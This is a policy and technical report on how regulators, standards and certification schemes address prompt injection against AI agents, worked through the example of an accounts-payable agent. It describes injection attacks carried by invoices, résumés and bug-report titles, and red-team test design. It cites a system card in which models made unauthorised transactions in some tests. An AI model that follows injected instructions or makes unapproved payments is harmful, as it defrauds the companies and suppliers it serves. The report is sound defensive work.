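The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in hiring, exam marking and consumer credit decisions, and AI safety components in products such as lifts. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its fifth paragraph also requires them to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities.

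An invoice with hidden instructions is an attempt of this kind, but the accounts-payable agent is probably not high-risk, because paying suppliers is not on the Act's list. Software that filters job applications is on the list. Article 15 would therefore cover an agent that reads résumés and can be tricked into emailing out other people's applications, but probably not the agent that pays a criminal, even if that mistake costs far more.

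The fifth paragraph lists data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, but not prompt injection. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before prompt injection had a name. The omission probably matters little, since the Act describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake, and a malicious résumé fits that description.

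The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. One of the main reasons was that the technical standards were late.

### How a standard creates a presumption of conformity

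"Appropriate" is too vague for a developer to build to. EU law deals with this through harmonised standards:

1. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard that supports particular legal requirements.
2. The bodies draft it and send it to their national members for comment.
3. If the Commission accepts the result, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
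4. From then on, the law presumes that a system that conforms to the standard meets the requirements the standard covers.

A supplier can still ignore the standard, but then has to show by its own reasoning that its system is secure enough. Most suppliers will probably prefer to follow the standard and be presumed compliant. An authority can challenge that presumption, but needs evidence that the system falls short. ETSI's EN 304 223 creates no presumption on its own, because the legal effect comes from a standard's citation in the Official Journal.

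The standard meant for Article 15(5) is still a draft, prEN 18282. The May 2026 version, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), states that it is subject to change and is not yet a European Standard. CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) gives the dates of the public enquiry as 15 May to 14 July and lists a formal vote as a later stage.

That vote may not happen. CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an "exceptional and temporary" measure that lets AI standards skip the vote if the enquiry goes well. Comments from the enquiry are then left for the next version. This should get a usable standard to suppliers sooner, but if a national body pointed out in July that the draft was weak on agents, the first edition could still have that weakness.

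### What the draft covers

The draft defines both direct and indirect prompt injection. In indirect injection, an attacker embeds instructions in data that the system later processes, to influence its behaviour "contrary to its intended use". Making a résumé reader email strangers this way clearly meets the definition. A fraudulent payment is more open to dispute, because a payment agent is meant to make payments. A supplier can avoid the dispute by describing the intended use narrowly, for example as paying only the account on file.

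For the five kinds of threat named in Article 15, the draft has separate clauses on measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control an attack. "Control" here means limiting or containing the consequences, which is narrower than its meaning in NIST's catalogue. The draft covers threats to generative AI, including language models, in a single clause of about a page, without those subdivisions. Data poisoning, as the draft uses the term, includes tampering with data that a system retrieves while running, so instructions planted in a supplier record could also fall under one of the detailed clauses.

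CEN and CENELEC leave conventional cybersecurity and human oversight to other standards. This avoids duplication, but limits on permissions and outgoing connections are mostly conventional cybersecurity, and approval of payments is human oversight. An assessor who checks an agent against this standard alone might therefore miss some of the best protections against hijacking.

The clauses on testing look more promising. They cover when in a system's life to test, what the attacker is assumed to know, red teaming and acceptance criteria. CAISI's tests showed that results depend heavily on the tester's effort, so a test report means little unless it describes the attacker. The draft is also meant to include "objective criteria", which EN 304 223 lacks, for deciding whether a measure is adequate.

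However, when a technique is not reasonably attainable, a supplier can use alternative measures if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. This situation could realistically arise with prompt injection. But under the Act, the supplier of a hiring system normally carries out its own conformity assessment, so outsiders might not read the justification until an authority asks for it.

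### When a manufacturer has to report an exploited flaw

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, already imposes some duties on manufacturers of "products with digital elements", which means most hardware and software sold in the EU. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since 11 September 2026, manufacturers who learn that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product have had to alert their country's response team within 24 hours and send more detail within 72. Penalties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. The rest of the law applies from 11 December 2027.

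For a prompt injection flaw to fall under this duty, three things have to be true:

- The flaw is in a product on the EU market. A company that builds an agent only for its own use has no product to report on, and an online service counts only if it is part of a covered product.
- There is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw. A researcher's demonstration is not enough.
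- The manufacturer knows about the exploitation, since the 24 hours run from that moment.

A flaw like EchoLeak would not meet the second condition, because Microsoft found no sign that criminals had used it. Manufacturers must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security, including those that could put malicious code on users' computers, whether or not the attacker got in through prompt injection. The unauthorised Cline release might have needed a report under this duty if it had happened after September.

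Suppose a company buys its accounts-payable agent from a software firm, and a criminal's invoice makes the agent pay the wrong account. If the firm's code pasted invoice text into its instructions to the model, as Cline's did with the titles of bug reports, the product has a flaw and the firm should report it. If the buyer switched off payment approval, the product may have worked as sold. Constantin makes this distinction between products and how companies deploy them, but it leaves a large gap because the damage from an injection depends heavily on the permissions the buyer gives the agent.

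The hardest case is when nobody made a mistake and the model followed a well-written injected instruction. The Act's definition of a vulnerability includes a "susceptibility", and every language model is susceptible to injection. A manufacturer could argue that this is a known limit of the technology and not a flaw in its product. Counting it as a vulnerability fits the purpose of the duty better, since an invoice containing an injection that worked on one customer's agent may also work on another's. It would also give authorities some of the incident data that OWASP lacks.

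### What American bank examiners may ask

A supervisor can put pressure on a company without a new rule by sending examiners to ask questions. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. Its *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, announced a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of super intelligence. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no enforceable standards and that the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves.

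The OCC tells examiners not to treat SI as a separate category of risk. In its view, SI can introduce, amplify or modify risks that banks already manage, such as operational, compliance and credit risk. There is a good case for this. A fraudulent payment costs the same whether a clerk or an agent prepared it, and the bank already has limits, fraud staff and auditors for payments. A separate SI department with deep knowledge of models might not know much about how criminals steal from banks.

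Prompt injection is hard to assign to one department because it concerns several. The cybersecurity team may treat a malicious invoice as fraud, while the fraud team treats it as a fault in the model. An examiner can check for this confusion by asking who would investigate a payment made on such an invoice. The framework's governance component helps because it includes naming an owner for each use.

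Controls could be stricter where failure would have worse consequences. By the OCC's reasoning, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. This is the right approach for prompt injection, because a hijacked agent can do only what its tools allow.

The framework has sixteen components. The middle column of this table draws on the summary in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The last column applies each component to a bank's own accounts-payable agent.

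| Component | What an examiner may consider | A question about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the agent may do, which data and systems it may access, and when a person has to review its work | Can it pay an account that is not on file? |
| Risk classification | Consequences, reversibility, autonomy and scope of permissions | How much could it pay out before anyone noticed? |
| Human control | Approval before an action, or monitoring with the practical ability to intervene | Does every payment wait for a person? |
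| Cybersecurity | Identity and access, secure development, monitoring and recovery, with permissions and tools as part of the attack surface | Which of its tools could it do without? |
| Performance monitoring | Average performance, and rare events that could cause material harm | Would one fraudulent payment in 10,000 stand out? |
| Operational resilience | Arrangements to detect, contain, suspend and recover | Can the bank stop it before a payment leaves? |

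The attack surface is everything an attacker could try to use. If it includes permissions and tools, an examiner has a reason to question a tool the agent doesn't need, even if the bank's filter has blocked every test injection. The monitoring component also suits prompt injection, because an agent can pay a criminal and still have an excellent average, such as 99.99% of invoices handled correctly.

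The testing component is less definite. According to Morrison Foerster, the range, rigour, frequency and independence of tests may depend on how material the use is. A bank should therefore test a payment agent more thoroughly than a drafting assistant. But the framework contains no prescriptive requirements, so an examiner has no fixed standard for deciding whether the testing was adequate. One bank could run AgentDojo's old attacks once, another could hire specialists to test every quarter, and both could say they had tested in proportion to the risk.

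Banks have reason to take even this guidance seriously. In 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued guidance on managing the risks of models, such as those that estimate credit losses, and banks had to treat it as an expectation. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that this guidance was a rule, according to *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker.

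The regulators replaced it in April 2026. The OCC (2026) states that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with the new version. The new version also excludes generative and agentic AI, but American Banker predicted that examiners would still ask banks how they monitor and test such systems. The November framework now gives examiners a list of things to ask about.

It is less clear what an examiner can do about a bad answer. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* describes standards that the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted in August 2026, which direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from concerns about process and documentation. A bank's failure to record who approved its agent's payments could look like a documentation problem until money goes missing. An examiner would have a stronger case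 after showing how much the agent could pay out without approval.

Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to scrap these limits because they could obstruct the oversight needed as AI-enabled risks grow. The objection is reasonable for prompt injection in particular, because few incidents have been recorded and examiners who wait for large losses will mostly act too late.

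### Defence contracts

Large buyers such as the Pentagon can require what regulators only suggest. Section 1513 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, directs the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires, building on existing standards such as NIST's. The Pentagon must then change its acquisition rules, or take similar action, so that contractors follow the framework. The act set 16 June 2026 as the date for a status report to Congress.

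Section 1513 concentrates on threats to the technology itself, such as tampering, theft and compromised suppliers. A framework limited to these threats could protect a model's files from spies and still leave the model liable to follow instructions in a malicious email. Section 1512, which requires a department-wide policy on AI security, does include prompt injection among the threats. The Pentagon could address this omission by adding that part of the policy to the contractors' framework.

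Section 1513 binds the Pentagon, but it will not bind suppliers until the Pentagon puts the framework into their contracts, which can take years. In 2019 the Pentagon announced its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which checks whether contractors protect sensitive information, and it began putting the certification into contracts in November 2025. The new framework may reach contracts sooner because it can extend that programme, which already has assessors and contract clauses. But those assessors mostly check ordinary computer systems, so they would need training to judge a test of an agent.

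### What the certificates cover

Even if no regulator asks a company about its agents, a customer may want a certificate. Three schemes are likely to come up, and they certify different things.

AIUC-1, from the startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is a standard for AI agents. It covers security, safety and reliability, among other subjects, and requires adversarial testing by an outside party.

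The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI is based on the AI Controls Matrix. At the first level, a supplier publishes its own answers to a questionnaire. The second level adds a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001.

That certificate covers the organisation's management system. The auditor checks whether the organisation assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks of its AI, acts on the results and keeps improving. A company can meet all of these requirements even if its agent follows malicious instructions in an invoice.

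| Scheme | What it assesses | Does it require adversarial tests of the agent? | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | An agent and the company's safeguards for it | Yes, by an outside party | Tests at least every three months, with a certificate valid for a year |
| STAR for AI | The supplier's answers on its controls, plus its management system at level 2 | No fixed programme of injection tests | No set interval for such tests |
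| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's management system | No, although the organisation has to evaluate its AI systems | Audits every year, with a new certificate every three years |

AIUC-1 comes closest to addressing a buyer's concerns about prompt injection, and its quarterly tests are useful because attacks improve within months. But a supplier can replace the model behind an agent the week after a test, and a certificate doesn't include an attack success rate. The buyer should ask for the test report, the version of the agent that the testers attacked, and the number of attempts they made.

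ISO/IEC 42001 is still useful for finding out whether a supplier has anyone responsible for fixing a newly discovered weakness. However, each certificate has a stated scope, which may cover only one product or office and may not include the agent for sale. Cline advertised SOC 2 compliance while a warning about its agent went unanswered for weeks, so a buyer might also send a question to the supplier's security address and see how long the reply takes.

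## What a baseline control against prompt injection must specify

A contract or an examiner's question is only as useful as the control it refers to. Companies and researchers disagree about whether prompt injection needs a new control or only additions to existing ones.

### The dispute over a new control

NIST asked the public this question in January 2026. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, focuses on risks that come from having a model inside the system, including indirect prompt injection. It sets aside risks that agents share with other software, such as flaws in login systems.

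NIST received more than 80 substantive comments in March. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) surveys them, and its first takeaway is "Don't build a new regime — extend the existing one." The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, agrees. It regards agents as an evolution of AI and wants new work to focus on what makes them unique, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. The argument may be right even though companies that have already paid to comply with NIST's standards have an interest in keeping them.

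FDD pointed out that a prompt injection attacker needs no access to the victim's systems. Many existing controls govern who can get in, and an attacker who only sends an email may not break any of them. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, told NIST that monitoring each agent separately cannot detect harm that arises from agents' interactions, even when nobody has compromised any of them. That is a reason for new controls on groups of agents, but prompt injection is a different problem because it starts with an attacker's text.

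### What SP 800-53 already covers

Five parts of NIST's catalogue bear most directly on the accounts-payable agent.

| Control | What it already covers | Where it fails for a malicious invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (AC-6) | Keeps the agent out of systems it doesn't need, such as the payroll | The agent needs permission to prepare payments |
| Information flow enforcement (AC-4) | Restricts where data can go, whoever has access to it | The company writes the policy and can ignore what happens inside a model |
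| Input validation (SI-10) | Checks the format, length and permitted values of inputs | An injection in ordinary English has a valid format |
| Logging (AU-2, AU-3 and AU-6) | Records and reviews who did what, when and with what result | The record need not identify the invoice that led to a payment |
| Penetration testing (CA-8) | Has skilled testers attack the system | The company chooses which systems to test, and complies whatever the result |

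AC-4 comes closest to what an agent needs. Its enhancement AC-4(1) compares labels on data with labels on the destination. In one NIST example, an organisation tags personal data so that software will not combine it with other types of data. FIDES applied a similar idea to agents five years later. AC-4(9) requires human review of flows that an organisation names, and NIST suggests it for cases that software cannot decide alone.

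A company could apply both to an agent now, but would have to work out much of the detail itself. AC-4(1) doesn't specify which label a model's output should get after the model reads a confidential record and a stranger's email. NIST also notes that most of AC-4's 32 enhancements are for specialised products that pass data between separate security domains, and that ordinary commercial products generally lack these capabilities. A finance department is unlikely to have anyone who has used such capabilities.

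SI-10 works well for structured data. If a field accepts numbers from 1 to 100, software can reject "387" and "abc". It can check an invoice's total in the same way, but not a paragraph of ordinary English. Read literally, the enhancement SI-10(6), "Prevent untrusted data injections," covers prompt injection. But NIST says organisations can do this with a parameterised interface or with output escaping, which uses special characters to mark text as data for a parser. A prompt has no equivalent of either. One assessor could therefore fail every agent that reads outside mail, while another could accept a pair of tags around the invoice as escaping.

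The logging controls have a smaller gap. AU-3 requires six facts about each event: its type, time, place, source, outcome, and the identities involved. For a fraudulent payment, the log might show that the accounts-payable agent successfully prepared a payment in the payment system at 10:42 for a particular clerk. That entry would be correct but would not lead an investigator to the invoice. However, AU-2 requires the organisation to explain why the events it logs are adequate for investigating incidents. An assessor could use that requirement to ask how the company would trace an injection.

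CA-8's explanatory text suits prompt injection well. It describes testing as a way to measure resistance within limits of time, resources and skill, all of which affect the results of attacks on agents. The control's red-team enhancement includes social engineering by email, which is much like sending an agent a false invoice. But CA-8 is only in the high baseline, and the overlays assume the moderate one, so an organisation could follow an overlay that left out CA-8 and never test its agent by attacking it.

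Separation of duties (AC-5) is also relevant because it addresses the abuse of authorised privileges, and a hijacked agent abuses the privileges it has been given. Finance departments commonly stop one person from both changing a supplier's bank details and preparing payments. But AC-5 covers the "duties of individuals", so a company could give both jobs to one agent and still comply.

### Which side has the better case

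The argument for extending existing controls is mainly practical. Assessors already know how to check them, and most of those in the table are in the moderate baseline. An agency that has to meet AC-4 would only need to decide how the control applies to an AI agent. NIST left its newest controls out of the baselines, so a separate control against prompt injection might not bind anyone for years. It could also encourage companies to buy a filter, record it under the new number and do nothing about the agent's permissions. The OCC's reasoning about banks also implies that a fraudulent payment is the same problem whether or not prompt injection caused it.

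The argument for a new control is that a company can meet every requirement in the table and its agent can still pay a criminal. None of those controls addresses how what an agent reads affects what it does next. NIST could describe this in a control's discussion section, but organisations don't have to follow that section. Existing access controls also developed around human users. An agent's record is a less reliable guide to its future behaviour than a long-serving clerk's, because the next email the agent opens can change what it does.

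Both arguments are sound and compatible. NIST could fill in the blanks of existing controls for most purposes and add one short enhancement to AC-4 for the missing connection. The enhancement might require that, once a model has read untrusted content, software outside the model blocks any consequential action that neither the organisation's policy nor an authorised person has allowed. The Coalition's position allows this, since the connection is what makes agents unusual. NIST seems open to it too, because in its January outline it asked reviewers about adding controls not yet in SP 800-53.

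### The elements of the control

The control must define which systems it covers. If it applies to "AI agents", a supplier could avoid it by calling its product an assistant. A safer definition covers any system in which a model reads untrusted content and its output can lead to a consequential action, including actions other software takes automatically, such as loading the web address in EchoLeak. Agents that pass text to each other should count as one system. Otherwise, a company could avoid the control by having one agent read invoices and another pay them.

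For each system, the company needs an inventory of everything the agent can read and every tool it can use. The inventory should state who could have written each source, down to individual fields in a supplier record and notes the agent saved earlier, and the largest loss that one use of each tool could cause. Inventories go out of date, so software should enforce this one. *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, a spring 2026 draft of the AISVS chapter on agents, requires a declaration of each tool's privileges, side effects and limits, which the software running the agent enforces. An assessor could add an undeclared tool and see whether the agent can call it.

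The control should also list forbidden outcomes, so that testers know what counts as a failure. For example, "The agent cannot pay an account that is not in the supplier's record" is specific enough to test, unlike "The agent resists prompt injection." It also applies when the model makes the mistake without an attacker. The list should cover the worst outcomes that the agent's tools make possible. It can't cover every harm, because some, such as a misleading summary, are much harder to define.

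The next element limits how an agent may combine untrusted content, sensitive data and consequential actions. Meta's Rule of Two is a reasonable starting point, but it applies to a session, so the control must define when a session ends. If an agent saves notes from an invoice and reads them the next morning, those notes are still untrusted. The control must also specify what enforces the limit. In OWASP's draft chapter, application code or a policy engine must make every access decision, so model output such as "the user is allowed to do this" has no effect. The code can restrict the values the agent supplies as well as its choice of tool, so an agent can use the payment tool without being able to choose the account.

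Approval needs more than a button. Suppose a clerk approves £4,800 for Harlow Paper and the software records only "yes". A hijacked agent might then change the account, or use the same approval twice. The draft chapter therefore requires the screen to show complete details, and requires each approval to expire, to work only once and to apply only to the exact action the clerk saw. One way to do this is to have the approval software compute a code

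$$t = \mathrm{MAC}_k(\text{payee}, \text{account}, \text{amount}, \text{clerk}, \text{nonce}, \text{expiry}),$$

where MAC is a message authentication code, $k$ is a secret key that the agent cannot obtain, and the nonce is a number that the software uses only once. Before releasing the money, the payment software computes the code again from the payment it is about to make. If anyone has changed the account, the two codes differ and the payment stops. The control should also state who may approve, and limit total payments as well as single ones.

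Logs should connect each action to the content the agent had read. The draft chapter's records include the user who started the task, the version of the policy that allowed the action, and the outcome. OWASP also recommends recording the model's version, the input and anything a filter blocked. It suggests a signed receipt for each event, with a fingerprint of the input and output, so investigators can detect later changes. Full copies of invoices can expose personal information, a risk NIST points out for any log that records inputs. A company could keep the fingerprints in its general log and store the invoices with tighter access. The control should also state who can suspend the agent in an incident, how quickly, and whom they have to tell.

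Some work will need an exception, and SP 800-53 already has a model for one. SI-10(1) lets only authorised people manually override input checks, and it requires an audit of each override. A control for agents should also require a written reason, a substitute protection and an end date, since an exception without an end date can easily become permanent.

Finally, the organisation has to set some values itself, because a £10,000 payment that is routine for a manufacturer would be alarming for a village school. The control should still give a maximum for each value, so that an organisation can't, for example, let approvals last a year.

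### Who has to do what

According to MITRE's entry for the prompt injection weakness, it can arise in the design, when an application does not distinguish trusted from untrusted input, and when programmers implement that design. The agent builder does both the design and the implementation, so it should have the largest share of the duties. But the builder cannot retrain a model it buys from another company, and may not know that a customer's supplier records contain text from strangers.

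A firm that buys a model and sells an agent built on it falls partly under NIST's planned overlay for AI developers and partly under the one for users of agents. The control should therefore assign duties by the work each party does, so a company that builds and runs its own agent has the duties of both roles.

| Party | Duties | Evidence it must pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to resist injection, test each version and announce changes | For the builder: success rates with the types of attack and number of attempts, known weaknesses, and instructions for labelling text by source |
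| Agent builder | Keep outside text out of the agent's instructions, and enforce limits, approvals and logging in ordinary software | For the customer: tool declarations, test results for the complete agent, and a list of settings that weaken its protections |
| Deploying organisation | Identify untrusted sources, set permissions and limits, train approvers and respond to incidents | For the assessor: the inventory, settings and exceptions. For the builder: incident reports and copies of injections that worked |

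If the model developer provides no test results, the builder can still meet its own duties, because a limit on payments works however easily an attacker can fool the model. The deploying organisation depends more on the builder than the builder does on the developer. Without the builder's evidence, it can't tell whether the agent can bypass the approval screen, so it should not connect the agent to real payments until it has tested this itself.

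An organisation that buys an agent should meet the same standard as one that builds its own. NIST's outline for predictive AI assumes the same threat-modelling methods whether an organisation develops a system or buys it, and that assumption would suit agents too. Customers also have to send evidence of attacks back to the agent's builder, because the builder cannot warn other customers about a malicious invoice it never sees.

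### An illustrative control for the accounts-payable agent

A weak control might consist of the single sentence "Inputs shall be sanitised." Published advice can be almost as brief. RAND, a US research organisation, lists "Implement strict input validation to filter harmful or sensitive data inputs" as a measure against eleven threats, including prompt injection. That may be a useful reminder for an engineer, but if it were a contract requirement, a company could meet it just by deleting odd characters from invoices.

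The control below shows what a more specific text could contain. **It is an illustration, and no standards body has published it.** The minimum version has eight requirements:

1. This control applies to the accounts-payable agent and to any other agent that exchanges text with it.
2. The company must keep an inventory of the text the agent can read, the people who can write that text, and the tools the agent can use. Software must block any source or tool that is not in the inventory.
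3. The payment software must reject any payment to an account that is not in the supplier's record. The agent must have no means of changing that record. Before employees change an account number, they must confirm it with the supplier by calling a telephone number already on file.
4. While the agent handles a supplier's invoice or email, software must limit it to that supplier's record and let it send email only to the address in that record. The agent must start work on each supplier with no text left over from another.
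5. The payment software must hold every payment until an authorised clerk approves it. The clerk's screen must take the payee, account and amount from the payment itself. An approval covers one payment and expires after a period that the company sets, of no more than 24 hours.
6. For each payment and email, the company must log the documents the agent had read, the tool's inputs, the model's version, any approval and the result. The agent must have no means of altering the log.
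7. A named employee must be able to suspend the agent within a time that the company sets, of no more than 15 minutes. If the company suspects an injection, it must keep the document and tell the agent's builder within one working day.
8. The finance director may grant a written exception for up to 30 days if the company puts a substitute protection in place. No exception may apply to requirement 3.

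The stricter version adds five more:

- A separate model without tools must read each invoice and return only the invoice number, date, amount and purchase order number. Software must check the format of each before the model that prepares payments receives it.
- Software must compare the amount with the purchase order and send any mismatch to a person.
- A second person must approve payments once one supplier's total for the day passes a limit that the company sets.
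- The payment software must bind each approval cryptographically to the payment's details.
- Outside testers must attack the complete system before launch, after every change of model or tool, and at least every three months.

The two versions use the idea of levels from OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*. The minimum is for any agent that can prepare payments, and the stricter version is for companies that could lose large sums. The first addition also makes SI-10 useful again, because software can check the format of a date or an amount even though it can't reliably assess a paragraph.

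Each change from the one-sentence version closes a particular gap:

| Gap in "Inputs shall be sanitised" | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It names nobody | Duties for the company, its software and named staff | An assessor knows whom to ask and what to examine |
| "Inputs" could mean only the clerk's request | An inventory of every source | The malicious text arrives in an invoice |
| "Sanitised" has no clear test | A list of payments that the software must reject | The result doesn't depend on the attacker's wording |
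| It covers text but not actions | Limits on records, email and payments | The protection still works after an injection has fooled the model |
| It requires no approval | A clerk's approval of the exact payment | A person can catch an error that the software allows |
| It leaves no trail | A log that links documents to actions, and deadlines for responding | The company can find the invoice and warn the builder |
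| It has no exceptions | Written exceptions with an end date | Staff have less reason to ignore the rule quietly |

Requirement 3 would block an instruction hidden in an invoice to pay a different account. Requirement 4 would block one to email out other suppliers' bank details, because the agent could not open their records. An injection that inflated the amount would get past the minimum version unless the clerk noticed it, but the stricter version would catch it by comparing the amount with the purchase order. Requirement 4 contains the connection missing from SP 800-53, and NIST could cover most of the other requirements by filling in existing controls.

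The minimum version also takes a lot of staff time. At one minute per invoice, a company with 400 invoices a day would spend almost seven hours approving them, and the clerk's attention would probably fade well before the end. A company that met the stricter version could reasonably release small payments automatically when the account, amount and purchase order all match and the software has ruled out a duplicate. An injection could then do little more than make the company pay a real supplier money it already owed.

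## How compliance can be tested and verified

An assessor can check most of the illustrative control without trying to fool the language model, for example by logging in as the agent and trying to pay an account that is not on file. Measuring how well the model itself resists a malicious invoice requires a different kind of test, which gives only an estimate.

### Evidence for each requirement

The table applies NIST's three methods to the minimum version of the control. Using all three helps because documents go out of date and staff may describe what they are supposed to do rather than what they do.

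| Requirement | Examine | Interview | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Diagrams and message records for every agent | Ask the IT team which agents exchange text | Put an unusual phrase in an invoice and search the other agents' inputs for it |
| 2. Inventory | The inventory, compared with the agent's actual settings | Ask finance staff who writes the notes in supplier records | Connect an unlisted tool and an unlisted mailbox, and see whether software blocks both |
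| 3. Account on file | The code that compares accounts, the agent's database rights and records of calls to suppliers | Ask a clerk to describe the last change of bank details | As the agent, try to pay an unlisted account and to edit a supplier's record |
| 4. One supplier at a time | The rules that limit records and email | Ask the builder what the agent remembers between jobs | During one supplier's job, request another supplier's record and email an outside address |
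| 5. Approval | The code behind the approval screen, and a sample of payments with their approvals | Ask clerks what they compare before they approve | Send payments with missing, expired and reused approvals |
| 6. Log | Entries for a sample of payments, and the log's access settings | Ask investigators how they would trace a payment | Plant a harmless instruction, have staff trace it, and try to alter the log as the agent |
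| 7. Suspension | The named employee's duties and past notices to the builder | Ask who takes over during holidays | Hold an unannounced drill and time it |
| 8. Exceptions | Each exception's reason, end date and substitute protection | Ask the finance director why it was necessary | Try to use an exception that has expired |

Interviews are least reliable for checking the approval step, since few clerks will admit to approving payments without reading them. With the finance director's agreement, the assessor could put some wrong payments into the approval queue, blocked so that no money can leave, and count how many the clerks approve.

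The stricter version adds similar checks. The assessor can put a sentence where an invoice's date should be and see whether the software rejects it, or send an invoice that doesn't match its purchase order. Several small payments to one supplier should require the second approver once their total passes the limit. To test the cryptographic binding, the assessor changes one digit of the account number after a clerk has approved the payment. For the outside tests, the assessor compares the report dates with the dates when the company changed its model or tools.

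### Checks at the tool boundary

The tool boundary is the point where the model's output reaches the ordinary software that carries out an action. Payment software, for example, receives a payee, an account, an amount and perhaps an approval, but not the text that led the model to request the payment. An assessor can therefore send the software the worst requests a hijacked agent could make, without first having to hijack the agent.

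The list of bad requests is fairly short. Besides the ones in the table, the assessor should send two payments at once with a single approval, because badly written software can let both through. The assessor must also look for other routes to the money, such as a browser tool that can open the bank's website. Passing these checks is strong evidence that the control works, but not proof, because an undiscovered bug or route could still defeat it.

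Asking the agent to make an unapproved payment is a poor test of the control, because a refusal may come from the model and not from the software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of the model in realistic workplace applications with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The model made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 6.8%, which fell to 4.3% when it was given a written policy on when to stop and ask the user. For the older GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. The policy helps, but the model can still fail to follow it. Payment software that holds every payment until somebody approves it would have stopped the remaining unauthorised transactions.

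None of the eight minimum requirements relies on the model to resist an injection, but its resistance determines how often the clerk is the last protection. If criminals send 1,000 invoices with hidden instructions to inflate the amount, the clerks have ten bad payments to catch when the model follows 1% of them and 500 when it follows half. Some published controls also depend on resistance directly, such as the European standard's requirement that systems withstand attack.

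### A valid test of the model's resistance

Testers should write their plan before they start, since choosing the goals and the scoring afterwards can make almost any agent look safe.

The plan should name the attacker's goals, which for this agent might include inflating a payment, paying an invoice twice and sending a supplier a misleading email. Testers should report the results for each goal separately, as CAISI recommends.

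The plan should also state what the attacker knows. In one of the automated attacks in Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, the attacker can see the system's output text but not its probability scores. An assessment should probably assume that the attacker knows more about the design, including the agent's instructions and filters, because a criminal can buy the same product and practise on it. But the attacker should control only the invoice or email, not the clerk's request.

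Testers need to see how each attempt fails so that they can write a better one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 warns that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security". The test plan should set the number of attempts in advance, and testers should count only those in which the agent opened the malicious content. Anthropic chooses the environments for its browser tests so that the model always encounters the attack.

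If every attack fails, testers should check the attack tool by running it against the agent with its filters switched off, or against an older model known to be weak. If the tool fails there too, the earlier failures are not evidence that the defence works.

During testing, the agent should have its real tools, connected to copies of the company's mailbox, supplier database and payment system. A simplified payment tool might lack an account check that would have stopped an attack, or a function that would have helped the attack succeed. The agent should also process a few hundred genuine invoices, including awkward ones such as an invoice with a real supplier's new address, to show that it still does its job.

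A program should check whether an attack succeeded by examining the actual payments and emails, as in AgentDojo, rather than relying on the agent's account of them. The scoring rule also has to cover attacks that partly succeed. If the model prepares an inflated payment and the purchase-order check stops it, testers should record both the model's failure and the control's success.

### What a clean result proves

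Suppose that testers make 300 attempts and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of no successes in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

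If 300 prompt injection attempts all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack success rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, all 300 would fail less than one time in twenty. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts with no successes. One success in 300 raises the bound only to about 1.6%.

The same formula applies to an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

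| Clean attempts in the test | 95% upper bound per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

If each prompt injection attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, an attacker who sends 300 malicious invoices has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A test in which all 300 attempts fail therefore cannot rule out a weakness that an attacker would almost certainly find with the same number of attempts.

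These calculations assume that attempts are independent and that the criminal is no better than the testers. Both assumptions are doubtful for prompt injection.

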